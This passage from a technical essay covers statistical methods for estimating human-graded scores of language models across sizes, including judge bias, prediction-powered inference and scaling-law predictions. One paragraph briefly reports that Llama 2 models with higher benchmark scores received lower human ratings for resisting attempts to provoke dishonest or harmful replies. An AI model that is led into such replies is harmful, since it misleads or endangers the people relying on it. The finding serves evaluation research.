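| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6 | 40.7 |

Both versions show larger models doing better, but they disagree about how much. From the smallest Alpaca to the largest, the score rises by 15.9 points on one and 9.8 on the other. (The Vicuna comparison has a further problem. The 13B model declined to write about 23% of the people and the 7B model about 9%, so the larger one may have scored higher partly by skipping obscure people.)

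Min and colleagues report that the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.99 across models. But the correlation would be the same if one version stretched or compressed the scale, which would change the size of a trend. The two versions also share their first two steps, so any mistakes there would affect both.

The human check of three systems also supports these scores, but only weakly. No two of those systems are known to be different sizes of the same model, one uses a search engine, and none resembles a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. The check does suggest that both versions understate differences. The gap between InstructGPT and PerplexityAI was 29.0 points according to human labels, 24.7 with the ChatGPT-based version and 20.5 with the LLaMA-based version. If both versions compressed Alpaca's scores to the same degree, the true gain from 7 to 65 billion parameters would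 be roughly 14 to 19 points, but this is a guess from three systems. The direction of the trend seems reliable, because it appears in both families under both versions and the gaps are large.

A direct check of 100 biographies from the smallest Alpaca and 100 from the largest would have cost only $800 at $4 per biography, and probably less, since Alpaca's biographies are short, at about 17 statements each. Lin and colleagues could check GPT-judge this way because they had human grades for every model size.

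### Judge bias

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, define judge bias as a model's average score from the judge minus its true average score. When both scores are simply right or wrong, it depends on three numbers:

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p) × b

Here b is the share of the model's outputs that are good, p is the probability that the judge accepts a good output, and q is the probability that it rejects a bad one. The first term counts bad outputs that the judge accepts and the second counts good ones that it rejects. If the two are equal, they cancel and the bias is zero, however many mistakes the judge makes.

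This explains an odd result in FActScore. The ChatGPT-based version was better than the LLaMA-based one at identifying unsupported statements, but it erred mostly in one direction, accepting statements that Wikipedia didn't support. The LLaMA-based version made more mistakes on InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's biographies, but these mistakes largely cancelled out.

For a scaling trend, what matters is whether the bias changes with model size:

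measured gap = true gap + (bias for the large model − bias for the small model)

A constant bias drops out of this formula. The next table uses invented scores for three sizes of one family.

| | Small | Medium | Large | Gap between large and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 50 | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Judge 8 points too generous to every size | 58 | 68 | 78 | 20 |
| Judge too generous by 0, 6 and 12 points | 50 | 66 | 82 | 32 |
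| Judge off by +15, +5 and −5 points | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 |

Every score in the second row is wrong, but the trend is right. The trend disappears in the last row, even though the judge's errors average only 5 points.

A judge's bias can vary with model size even when its accuracy doesn't. As with FaithJudge, a judge that makes both kinds of mistake at the same rates for every size still shrinks the measured gaps between sizes.

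A judge's accuracy can also differ between model sizes. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists known tendencies of language-model judges, such as giving higher scores to longer answers, certain styles and their own outputs. If larger models in a family write longer or more polished answers, a judge may give them higher scores for that reason and so overstate the effect of size.

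Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of a model's outputs can still bias the model's score by up to 10 points in either direction, because its mistakes may all push the score the same way. The measured gap between two model sizes could therefore be wrong by 20 points. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which it is 79% accurate, the order of the top ten models changed a lot.

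They also prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 70 of them. A small, a medium and a large model all get those 70 right, plus 5, 10 and 20 of the others, so their true scores are 75, 80 and 90. The judge marks the extra right answers wrong and the models' wrong answers right, so it scores them 95, 90 and 80. An evaluator would report inverse scaling even though accuracy rises with size. The example is extreme, since it needs questions with only two possible answers and models that get every question right that the judge does. But it shows why using a judge weaker than the models it grades is particularly risky when measuring the effect of size.

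### Prediction-powered inference

If people grade some of the outputs that the judge has graded, the evaluator can estimate the bias and subtract it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four coauthors named this method prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Science* in 2023, though Dorner and colleagues note that an equivalent method for this case dates from 2018. The evaluator takes a random sample of n outputs for people to grade, while the judge grades those and N others:

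estimate = average judge score on the N outputs + average of (human score − judge score) on the n outputs

The first part has the judge's bias in it. The second part is, on average, the same bias with the opposite sign. The two cancel, so the estimate is correct on average, however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

The first term becomes tiny when the judge grades thousands of outputs. The second is small if the judge and the graders usually agree or always differ by the same amount.

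Suppose a model writes 2,200 answers, people grade a random 200 of them, and the judge grades all of them. The judge accepts 70% of the 2,000 answers that only it grades. On the other 200, it accepts 144 (72%) and people accept 126 (63%). The judge overestimates the acceptance rate by about 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 9 = 61%.

The precision of the estimate also depends on how often the judge and the human labelers disagreed. Say the judge accepted 24 answers that people rejected, and rejected 6 that people accepted. The standard error is then 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 using the 200 human labels alone.

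This basic version can also do harm. If the judge's scores have little to do with the human ones, subtracting one from the other adds noise, and the human labels alone would have been better. The tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average human score on the n outputs + λ × (average judge score on the N outputs − average judge score on the n outputs)

With λ = 0 it ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the basic version. Another way to read the formula is that the judge reveals whether the sample was lucky. In the example, it accepted 72% of the 200 sampled answers but only 70% of the others, so the sample was probably a little easier than average, and the evaluator should lower the human score somewhat. The best weight is

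λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)]

which is 0.66 here. The tuned estimate is 63 + 0.66 × (70 − 72) = 61.7%, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Getting the same precision without a judge would take about 340 human labels instead of 200.

Both versions need people to grade a random sample of answers. If they graded only the answers that looked doubtful, the judge's average error on those would be a poor estimate of its error on the rest.

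### What a judge is worth in labels

With the best weight and plenty of judge scores, the variance of the tuned estimate is

Var(human) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. So n labels with the judge are worth n / (1 − r²) labels without it, and the share of labels that the judge saves is r². The table shows what this means for 200 labels and a true score near 70%.

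| Correlation r | Gain, 1/(1 − r²) | 200 labels are worth | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1 | 200 | 3.2 |
| 0.18 | 1.03 | 207 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,053 | 1.4 |

In the first section's example, an evaluator could grade 600 outputs from each of five flagship models or 200 from each of fifteen models. With a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human labels, 200 labels per model would give about the same precision as 600, so the evaluator could cover all fifteen models as precisely as the five. The added cost would be running the judge and collecting more outputs. Even with a correlation of 0.7, the standard error for each model would be 2.3 points instead of 1.9.

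Judges can fall far short of this. The correlation of 0.18 comes from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026), which compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with human votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on 5,360 comparisons between an older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, and various others. GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters 72% of the time. Voters preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview in 76% of these comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them more often without identifying any of its losses.

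The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 chose this model in about 80% of the comparisons, only 4 percentage points more than the voters did. Yet in the published experiments with 100 to 500 human labels, tuned PPI was only marginally more precise than the human labels alone. A judge can therefore have a small bias and still save almost no labels. Individual votes are partly a matter of taste, so even an excellent judge might not predict them well, but factual grading should be easier.

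Xu and Sun got better results by using GPT-5.2's verdicts only where they expected it to agree with the voter. They trained a simple classifier to predict this agreement from the text. They applied the same filter to comparisons with and without human votes, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

The number of items can also limit the gain, since many benchmarks don't have thousands of them. If people grade a share π of all the items, the gain given by Zhang and colleagues is

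1 / (1 − (1 − π) × r²)

On Challenge 300, with 100 of the 300 questions graded and a correlation of 0.7, the gain would be about 1.5 instead of 1.96. Zhang and colleagues also show that the gain can vary between groups of items, because a judge may be informative on algebra but not on geometry, so they estimate the judge's weight separately for each group.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model it grades, as often happens with a new flagship. They prove that r² is then at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed for a given precision, no matter how many outputs it grades.

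The proof makes several assumptions:

- Human and judge scores are both simply right or wrong. (A slightly weaker limit applies if the judge's scores are continuous.)
- The judge agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model's outputs are good.
- The estimate is correct on average, and uses only the scores, without modelling how they depend on the prompt.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the judge also makes 200 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 200 wrong answers and, by mistake, 200 right ones. Only half of its rejections are then correct, which gives an r² of 0.375 and a gain of 1.6. If the judge instead accepted 100 wrong answers and rejected 100 right ones, the gain would be only 1.16. Even in the best case, the gain approaches 2 only as the error rates of the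 model and the judge fall toward zero together.

The second assumption is the most likely to fail. It is that the judge's agreement with people is comparable to the model's own score, which makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. But checking a statement against a Wikipedia passage is easier than recalling the fact from memory, and FaithJudge gets earlier summaries with human notes on their errors. In such cases a judge could agree with people more often than the model is right, even if the judge is generally the weaker model. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use the text, like Xu and Sun's filter.

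In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw gains above a factor of two, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

### Whether the largest model needs more of the labels

That last finding seems to be a reason for people to grade mainly the largest model. If a judge can save more than half of the human labels on a family's small models but not on its flagship, human labels are hardest to replace on the flagship. This is consistent with the theorem, whose limit doesn't apply when the judge agrees with people more often than the model is right.

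We can work out how much difference it makes for a judge that agrees with people on 90% of every model's outputs and makes equally many mistakes in each direction. In that case

r = 1 − 0.1 / (2b(1 − b))

where b is again the model's true score.

| True score | Correlation r | Labels saved | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.44 | 20% | 249 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 47% | 379 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 58% | 477 |
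| 50% | 0.80 | 64% | 556 |

So the same judge is worth much more on a model that is right half of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time. (For a really poor model the advantage disappears. At a true score of 10% the gain is the same as at 90%.)

But that doesn't mean the largest model should get most of the labels, because right-or-wrong scores vary most near 50%. Suppose an evaluator has 200 labels to measure the gap between a large model at 90% and a small one at 50%. Without a judge, the best split is 75 labels for the large model and 125 for the small one. With the judge, the best split is nearly even, at about 95 and 105, and the standard error of the gap falls from 5.7 points to 4.0.

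A split of 200 and 0 would not work the same way, because PPI needs some human labels from each model it scores. Without them, the evaluator has to borrow the correction from another model, and *FActScore* shows how large the resulting error can be. The LLaMA-based version underestimated PerplexityAI by 9.9 points. If people had checked only that system, the best of the three, and the team had added 9.9 points to every estimate, InstructGPT would have received 51.0 instead of its true 42.5. The uncorrected estimate was off by only 1.4 points.

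*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that comparing models with a corrected judge is more fragile than scoring one model, because the assumptions behind the correction may hold better for some models than for others. Two sizes of one family are probably more alike than InstructGPT and a search engine, so a correction might transfer better between them. An evaluator can check this only by grading some of the smaller model's outputs.

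### Measuring the gap directly

An evaluator can also estimate how much better the large model is by applying PPI to the difference in scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for translation systems. People grade both systems' translations of the same segments, so each segment has a human score difference and an automatic one. The share of labels saved is the squared correlation between these two sets of differences, which can be much lower than for single scores.

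To see why, suppose half of the variation in scores comes from how hard each item is, and the other half from how well a particular model handles it. The judge captures difficulty perfectly, but its scores for the model-specific half have a correlation of only 0.4 with the human ones. For a single model, the overall correlation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which saves 49% of the labels. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on the same item cancels out the difficulty and leaves a correlation of 0.4, which saves 16%.

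The table gives the variance of the estimated gap under these assumptions, scaled so that 1 is the variance with human labels on the same items and no judge.

| | Human labels only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Same items for both models | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Giving both models the same items helps about as much as using the judge, at no extra cost. Using both is best, but the second improvement is small because the judge's scores mostly reflect item difficulty, which the shared items already account for. The share of variation that comes from difficulty differs between tasks, and Gao and colleagues show that it's impossible to determine from theory alone which design is more efficient. On the six WMT datasets they tested, using the same segments was generally better.

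They propose choosing automatic metrics by how many labels they save. Their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR) is the squared correlation of the differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A metric with a ratio of 0.4 would let people grade about 40% fewer segments for the same precision. A metric can have a high ratio even if it correlates negatively with human judgments, because PPI can use negative correlations too. On the WMT data, PPSR distinguished between metrics better than the usual measures did and gave more stable rankings.

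However, an average over all pairs may be a poor guide to sizes within a family. Two sizes with similar training might make similar mistakes, which could be harder for a metric to distinguish than the mistakes of unrelated systems. An evaluator could compute the ratio separately for pairs from the same family, since it requires only outputs that people have already graded.

### How many outputs people should grade

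So far the judge's work has been free. In practice it costs something, especially if the judge is an expensive model, and the evaluator has to divide the money. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best division for the basic version of PPI. The judge grades every output, and people grade a random share of them:

share for people = √[(judge's price / human price) × D / (V − D)]

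V is the variance of the human scores, and D is the average squared difference between judge and human scores. With right-or-wrong scores, D is the share of outputs on which the judge and the humans disagree. If D is almost as large as V, or larger, the judge isn't worth using and it's better to have people grade everything.

Take the judge with 90% agreement again, so that D is 0.10, and suppose a human label costs $4 and a judge's label 5 cents, roughly as for FActScore. The evaluator has $500 for each of two models:

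- For the small model, with a true score of 50%, V is 0.25 and people should grade about 9% of the outputs. The money pays for about 1,200 outputs, 110 of them with human labels, and the standard error is 3.2 points. Spending everything on human labels would buy 125 of them and give 4.5 points.
- For the large model, with a true score of 90%, V is only 0.09. The judge disagrees with people more than the human scores vary, so people should grade all 125 outputs, and the standard error is 2.7 points.

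Under the rule, people label 9% of one model's outputs and 100% of the other's, yet the number of human labels is nearly the same. The tuned version could still benefit slightly from the judge for the large model.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the probability of human grading vary by output. People should grade a larger share of the outputs the judge often gets wrong than of those it nearly always gets right. The best probability is proportional to the judge's typical error on such an output, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the estimate correct on average, the evaluator divides each human correction by the probability that a person would grade that output. A correction to an output with a 10% chance of human grading counts ten times, because it also stands in for nine similar outputs that people didn't grade.

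In their experiments, this method reached the same precision at a far lower cost on tasks where some items were much harder than others. If the judge's errors are spread evenly, it does no better than labeling a random share of items. The evaluator also needs to know the judge's errors before choosing what to label, which the team calls a "cold-start" problem. The judge's own estimates of its uncertainty are an imperfect substitute. For a family of models, learning the pattern of errors from the largest model alone would be risky, because outputs that are easy to judge when a strong model writes them may be harder to judge when a weak one does. Each size therefore needs a small random sample first.

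### Rankings from votes that people cast adaptively

Human votes aren't always a random sample. Public arenas often choose which two models to show next based on the votes so far, much as WMT now gives more labels to the leading systems. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to votes collected this way.

They point out how uncertain such rankings can be. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the votes were compatible with the top model ranking anywhere from 1st to 29th, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

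Their method, PP-Rank, divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair of models. Without this step, the pairs shown most often would have too much influence, and the ranking could depend on how the platform chose pairs, even with unlimited votes. PP-Rank then adds a judge's predictions for prompts that nobody voted on, with a separate weight for each pair. With enough data, the result is at least as precise as with the votes alone.

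In partly simulated tests with real prompts, answers and judge scores, PP-Rank gave narrower intervals than human votes alone and confirmed more rankings between pairs of models. With the judge, a platform can also show cheaper comparisons more often without losing precision. In fully simulated tests, this cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53%. Similar savings in practice could help evaluators include flagship models that they now leave out because of running costs.

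Sargent and colleagues prove that a platform must choose pairs at random unless the judge is perfect. Since no real judge is, every pair needs some chance of appearing. This matters for comparing model sizes, because a platform trying to separate its top models has little reason to show a family's smallest model next to its largest. If that pair has a 2% chance of appearing, each vote on it counts 50 times, and a few unusual votes can shift the estimated gap a lot. A good judge reduces this noise because the votes only have to correct its mistakes.

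## Predicting human scores for models that nobody graded

When people have graded only the largest model in each family, prediction-powered inference can't correct the scores of the smaller models. But plenty of other scores are usually available for those models, because automatic judges can score their answers and developers publish their results on standard tests. Several methods estimate how these scores relate to human judgments on the graded models, then apply the same relation to the ungraded ones.

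### Tensor factorisation

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, combine the scores of many automatic judges, each of which may be weak. Their method describes every model, item and rater by a short list of numbers, one for each of L hidden factors. A model's number is its skill on that factor, an item's number is how much the item calls for it, and a rater's number is how much the rater cares about it. The quality of model m on item p, in the eyes of rater r, is then

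Ψ(m, p, r) = Σ Θ(m, l) × A(p, l) × Γ(r, l), summed over the factors l = 1 to L

All the human graders together count as one rater. The values of Ψ form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, and writing it as a sum of products like this is called tensor factorisation.

Nobody decides in advance what the factors mean. The method finds them in two stages:

1. From the automatic scores alone, it estimates the numbers for the models, the items and the judges.
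2. It freezes the numbers for models and items, and uses the human labels to estimate only the human rater's numbers.

The second stage needs few labels because it estimates few parameters. With the team's ten factors and a five-point scale, it estimates ten weights and the four cutoffs between grades.

Here is an invented example with two factors that happen to correspond to accuracy and polish. Suppose the first stage has produced these numbers from the scores of several judges, one of which is shown:

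| | Accuracy | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 2 | 2 |
| Small model | 1 | 2 |
| Item 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Automatic judge | 0.5 | 1 |

People have graded only the large model, and their grades put its quality at 2.5 on item 1 and 2.0 on item 2. If a and b are the human weights for accuracy and polish, then

item 1: (2 × 1)a + (2 × 0.5)b = 2a + b = 2.5

item 2: (2 × 0.5)a + (2 × 1)b = a + 2b = 2.0

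so a = 1 and b = 0.5. With these weights, the small model's predicted quality is 1 × 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 on item 1, and it also comes to 1.5 on item 2. The large model averages 2.25, so the predicted gap is 0.75. By the judge's own weights the two models average 2.25 and about 1.88, a gap of only half that size, because the judge cares more about polish, on which the models are equal. The method has corrected this without a single human label on the small model.

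A logistic formula turns a model's quality, Ψ, into the probability of each grade. With two grades and a cutoff of 1, the probability of a good grade is 1 / (1 + e^−(Ψ − 1)), or 62% for the small model. When people compare two answers instead, the formula uses the difference between the two models' qualities.

### How well it predicted

The team tested the method on three existing sets of human labels. In Gecko, people chose which of two generated images better matched a description. BiGGen Bench has 1-to-5 grades for language models' answers, and LMArena has visitors' votes between two answers.

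| | Graded models | Human labels | Automatic judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko | 4 | about 18,000 | 8 |
| BiGGen Bench | 4 | 2,780 | 15 |
| LMArena | 10 | nearly 5,000 | 24 |

For Gecko and LMArena, every judge was the same cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with different instructions. For example, one judge was told to act as a strict fact-checker and another as a beginner who is put off by jargon.

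Maia Polo and colleagues first tested how well the method predicted individual held-out human labels over 30 random splits of the data, and compared it with three baselines. The first gave each model a single overall strength and ignored the items. The second let models differ from item to item but used no automatic scores. The third, used only for LMArena, started from a language model trained to predict how models rank on a given prompt. The new method did better overall at different label budgets, but the second baseline caught up on Gecko when it had enough human labels, because Gecko has several per item.

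With 10% of the human labels (fewer than two per item on Gecko and fewer than one for every two items on BiGGen Bench), the method could also rank models within narrow categories, such as images that require counting objects. But those labels came from all of the models, so this result shows that an evaluator can collect fewer labels for each model, not that it can leave some models ungraded.

To test predictions for ungraded models, the paper held out one model at a time. The method estimated the held-out model's skills from its automatic scores, kept everything else fixed, and predicted its average human score or its win rate against each of the other models. The paper presents the results as scatter plots and describes the estimates as precise, but gives no average error. On Gecko and LMArena, the method picked the right winner for most pairs of models.

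No test predicted scores for a family's small models from human grades of large models alone. LMArena's ten models include some from the same family, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku. But when Flash-Lite was held out, the method still had human votes on Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so it had already learned how people react to small models. An evaluator who grades only flagships has no votes on small models.

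A stricter test, which would need no new labels, would be to withhold all votes on Flash-Lite, Haiku and GPT-4o mini at once and predict the three from the other seven models. If every pair of models has about the same number of votes, a little under half of the votes, about 2,300, would remain for fitting the human weights.

Simulations with ten models and twenty judges tested the confidence intervals more thoroughly. The simpler 95% interval contained the true value 97% of the time with 100 human labels on 100 items, but only 85% to 92% of the time with 500 labels on 500 items. Extra human labels narrow these intervals without correcting errors left over from the first stage. A slower method that repeats both stages on simulated data contained the true value 93% to 99% of the time, but its intervals were 15% to 24% wider. The simulations generated human labels from the prediction method's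 own formula, so they can't show whether real people's judgments follow it.

Other simulations tested judges that share a bias. Judges that disagreed with people did no harm as long as they differed among themselves. Even judges that scored the opposite way from people were useful, because the second stage can give a factor a negative weight. The error roughly doubled when all twenty judges were near-copies of each other and measured something unrelated to what people cared about. This is a reason to be cautious about panels built from a single model, like those for Gecko and LMArena.

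### Judged scores for 103 models

An evaluator could also skip the human labels and look at how the judges' scores change with model size. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) did this in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, using five automatic judges to score answers from 103 models. Their benchmark has 765 items covering nine abilities, and each item has its own guide to what deserves a 1 or a 5.

They report that scores rise smoothly and predictably with size. On a logarithmic scale, size explained 47% of the variation among 28 base models and 22% among 61 chat models. (The other 14 models are proprietary, with no published size.) So most of the variation between models came from something other than size, as one would expect when families differ in training. Within one family the rise is much smoother. These are the scores of the Qwen1.5 base models, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, with a simple average over the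 eight abilities on which base models took part:

| Qwen1.5 | Average | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.83 | 1.58 | 2.01 |
| 1.8B | 2.36 | 1.98 | 2.48 |
| 4B | 2.71 | 2.45 | 3.33 |
| 7B | 2.87 | 2.65 | 3.10 |
| 14B | 3.11 | 3.00 | 2.58 |
| 32B | 3.31 | 3.31 | 3.33 |
| 72B | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.94 |

The exception is safety, where the score drops by 0.75 points between 4 and 14 billion parameters before it recovers. If the scores vary about as much from item to item as they did among chat models, the drop is around three standard errors, so it is probably more than noise. It could still be a quirk of the judge. Human grades would settle that, but no one graded any Qwen answers by hand.

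Outside the multilingual tasks, people graded only four of the 103 models: Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral 7B and Mixtral come from the same developer but have different designs, so the human labels don't allow a clean comparison of sizes. On individual answers, the best judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with the human scores, ranging from 0.48 on understanding other people's thoughts to 0.72 on sticking to the given context. These correlations may be slightly too high, because raters qualified only if their scores on four trial items had a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's, which will have excluded some people who disagreed with it for good reasons.

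A judged trend is therefore weaker evidence than a human-graded one. The judge's bias may change with model size, and we can't tell from four mid-range models how it changes between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. However, the average Qwen score nearly doubles over that range, and the bias would have to shift a great deal to produce such an increase. Kim and colleagues also found almost no link between an answer's length and its score. Scores probably do rise with model size, but the slope and the dip in safety are much less certain.

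Checking the predicted scores would have been affordable. The project paid its raters £2,667 for 2,780 graded answers, a little under £1 each. At that rate, grading the smallest and largest Qwen1.5 models on the same 695 items would have cost about £1,300.

### Observational scaling laws

Judges have to read every new answer, but most models already have standard benchmark scores, so using those scores takes even less work. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses such scores to predict results on harder or more expensive tests.

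They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and found that three underlying numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. They call these numbers capabilities, S, and propose two relations:

S = θ × log(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ between families

logit(costly score) = β · S + α, where β and α are the same for all families

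Model families differ in how much capability they get from a given amount of compute, but two models with the same capabilities should get the same human score, even if they come from different families. Within families, the main capability closely followed the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9.

This offers a way around the problem with Challenge 300, where four scores could not determine four family effects and a slope. Cheap benchmarks measure what each family's training has achieved, so the family effects are no longer unknown. The four remaining unknowns are α and the three parts of β. Four graded models provide just enough scores to fit these exactly, with none left over to check the fit.

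Ruan and colleagues tested the laws by fitting them on weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. Their standard split used 47 models up to the scale of Llama 2 7B to predict 30 larger ones. The laws gave better predictions than compute or parameter counts did, and GPT-4's results as an agent could be predicted from weaker models. The team also published its predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, where they held up well. These are strong results, but an evaluator who has graded only flagships needs to predict the scores of weaker models from those of stronger ones. The predicted scores also came from automatic tests rather than from people.

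Human scores for small models are hard to predict from flagships because flagships tend to have similar benchmark scores. By the slope formula from the section on Challenge 300, a narrow spread makes the slope imprecise. Suppose five graded flagships have benchmark averages with a standard deviation of 5 points, the small models' benchmark averages are 30 points lower, and human scores scatter around a straight line by 3 points. The predicted human score of a small model then has a standard error of 8.7 points. If people also grade one small model, the standard error for the other small models falls to 4.1 points.

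The team also worked out which models to test when there is money for only a few. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as all 47. The recommended sets contain several sizes per family, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But the search could only include or exclude whole families, so this isn't evidence that several sizes are better than one.

Later work has been less optimistic about predictable trends. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict task scores from how well models predict text. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. Those laws are of a different kind, with a single predictor, but the result is a reason not to assume that a new task will behave like the old ones. *Prescriptive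 Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to another problem, raised by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which is that developers who train on test tasks can make scores look more predictable while distorting comparisons between older and newer models.

Families may also differ in ways that a shared formula leaves out. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for such differences, on the grounds that an earlier law for benchmark scores may have lost accuracy by ignoring them. If families differ in how their capabilities translate into human ratings, there are again unknown effects for each family, and one graded size per family is too few.

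Some newer methods are meant to show when a prediction can be trusted. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in missing benchmark scores and estimates how reliable each prediction is, partly from how much different predictors disagree. *CollabEval* (2026) predicts a new model's results on skipped items from other models' past results, then corrects the predictions with prediction-powered inference, which requires some actual scores for the new model.

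### Human ratings of four Llama 2 sizes

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared cheap benchmarks with human ratings across four sizes of a single family, the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. More than 2,000 people compared the models' replies with GPT-3.5's on over 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations, with at least three people per comparison. The team then ran the four models on 160 automatic benchmarks.

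They predicted each size's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three sizes. Most predictions were close to the actual ratings. In one of the four rounds, they predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's ratings using a formula fitted to the three larger models. An evaluator who graded only the largest model would want to make nearly the same prediction, but would have one graded model to work from instead of three.

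Schaeffer and colleagues warn, though, that four models provide thin evidence. Each formula used about 150 predictors but was fitted to only three models. If ratings rise with size, a line drawn through the other three sizes might predict the fourth about as well without any benchmarks. The correlations between benchmarks and human ratings are also weaker evidence than they look. For two unrelated, normally distributed measures, a correlation based on four points is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it will exceed 0.8 by chance one time in ten.

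The exceptions are more informative. Human ratings for safety, and for resisting attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful replies, fell as most benchmark scores rose. The team suggests that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that existing safety benchmarks may be poor. Ratings for help with language and for open questions had no clear relation to most benchmarks. An evaluator who assumed that better benchmark scores meant higher human ratings on every kind of prompt would have got the direction wrong for safety.

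### STEM: one family as a measuring scale

A family with many graded sizes can also help place models outside that family. In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on six automatically scored benchmarks. They kept each item that every model below a certain size got wrong and every model from that size up got right. Each of these items marks a point on a scale. To place a new model, the evaluator gives it an equal number of items from each point and looks for where its accuracy first drops sharply.

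In 100 trials with 100 items each, the method always placed Llama 3 8B between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and GLM4 9B between those with 1.7 and 4 billion. Both placements matched the full benchmarks. Random selection placed Llama correctly in every trial and GLM4 in 88% of them, so the method had a small advantage, and the evidence for it comes from two models.

Building the scale with human graders would mean grading every size of one model family on a large pool of items. After that, each new model would need perhaps 100 labels. This could suit an evaluator who expects to test many models, if the items that separate the sizes of Qwen3 also separate other models. Hu and colleagues list that assumption among the threats to their results.

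The selection excludes between 13% of items (on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems) and 66% (on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions) because they didn't follow the required pattern. When a smaller model succeeds where a larger one fails, Hu and colleagues take it as a sign that the smaller one had memorised the item. But lucky guesses explain much of this on GPQA, which offers four options per question. If a question were beyond all eight models and each guessed at random, the answers would break the pattern 85% of the time.

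This method also assumes that larger models are better. The TruthfulQA question about smashing a mirror would be among the first removed, because the smallest GPT-3 did better on it than the largest. A benchmark made this way can give a rough estimate of a model's ability but could never reveal inverse scaling.

### The assumption behind all of these methods

All these predictions assume that the relation between cheap signals and human judgment is the same for ungraded models as for graded ones. The relation can be complicated, and the judges can be biased, as long as the bias is the same for both groups. Near-Negative Distinction similarly assumes that a model's preferences among old answers reflect the quality of its own answers.

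This can fail when small models make mistakes that large models never make. In the two-factor example, suppose people also care about coherence, and the large model is always coherent but the small one often isn't. Coherence then adds the same amount of quality to every answer from the large model. Graders who value coherence would give the same grades as graders who are simply generous, and we couldn't tell them apart with any number of labels on the large model. If coherence were really worth 1 point of quality and the small model had none, the small model's chance of a good grade would be 38% instead of the predicted 62%.

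Training a model to score well on automatic metrics can also break the relation between those metrics and human scores, as probably happened with the small translation model Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT. A formula fitted to general-purpose flagship models would have greatly overestimated that model's human score.

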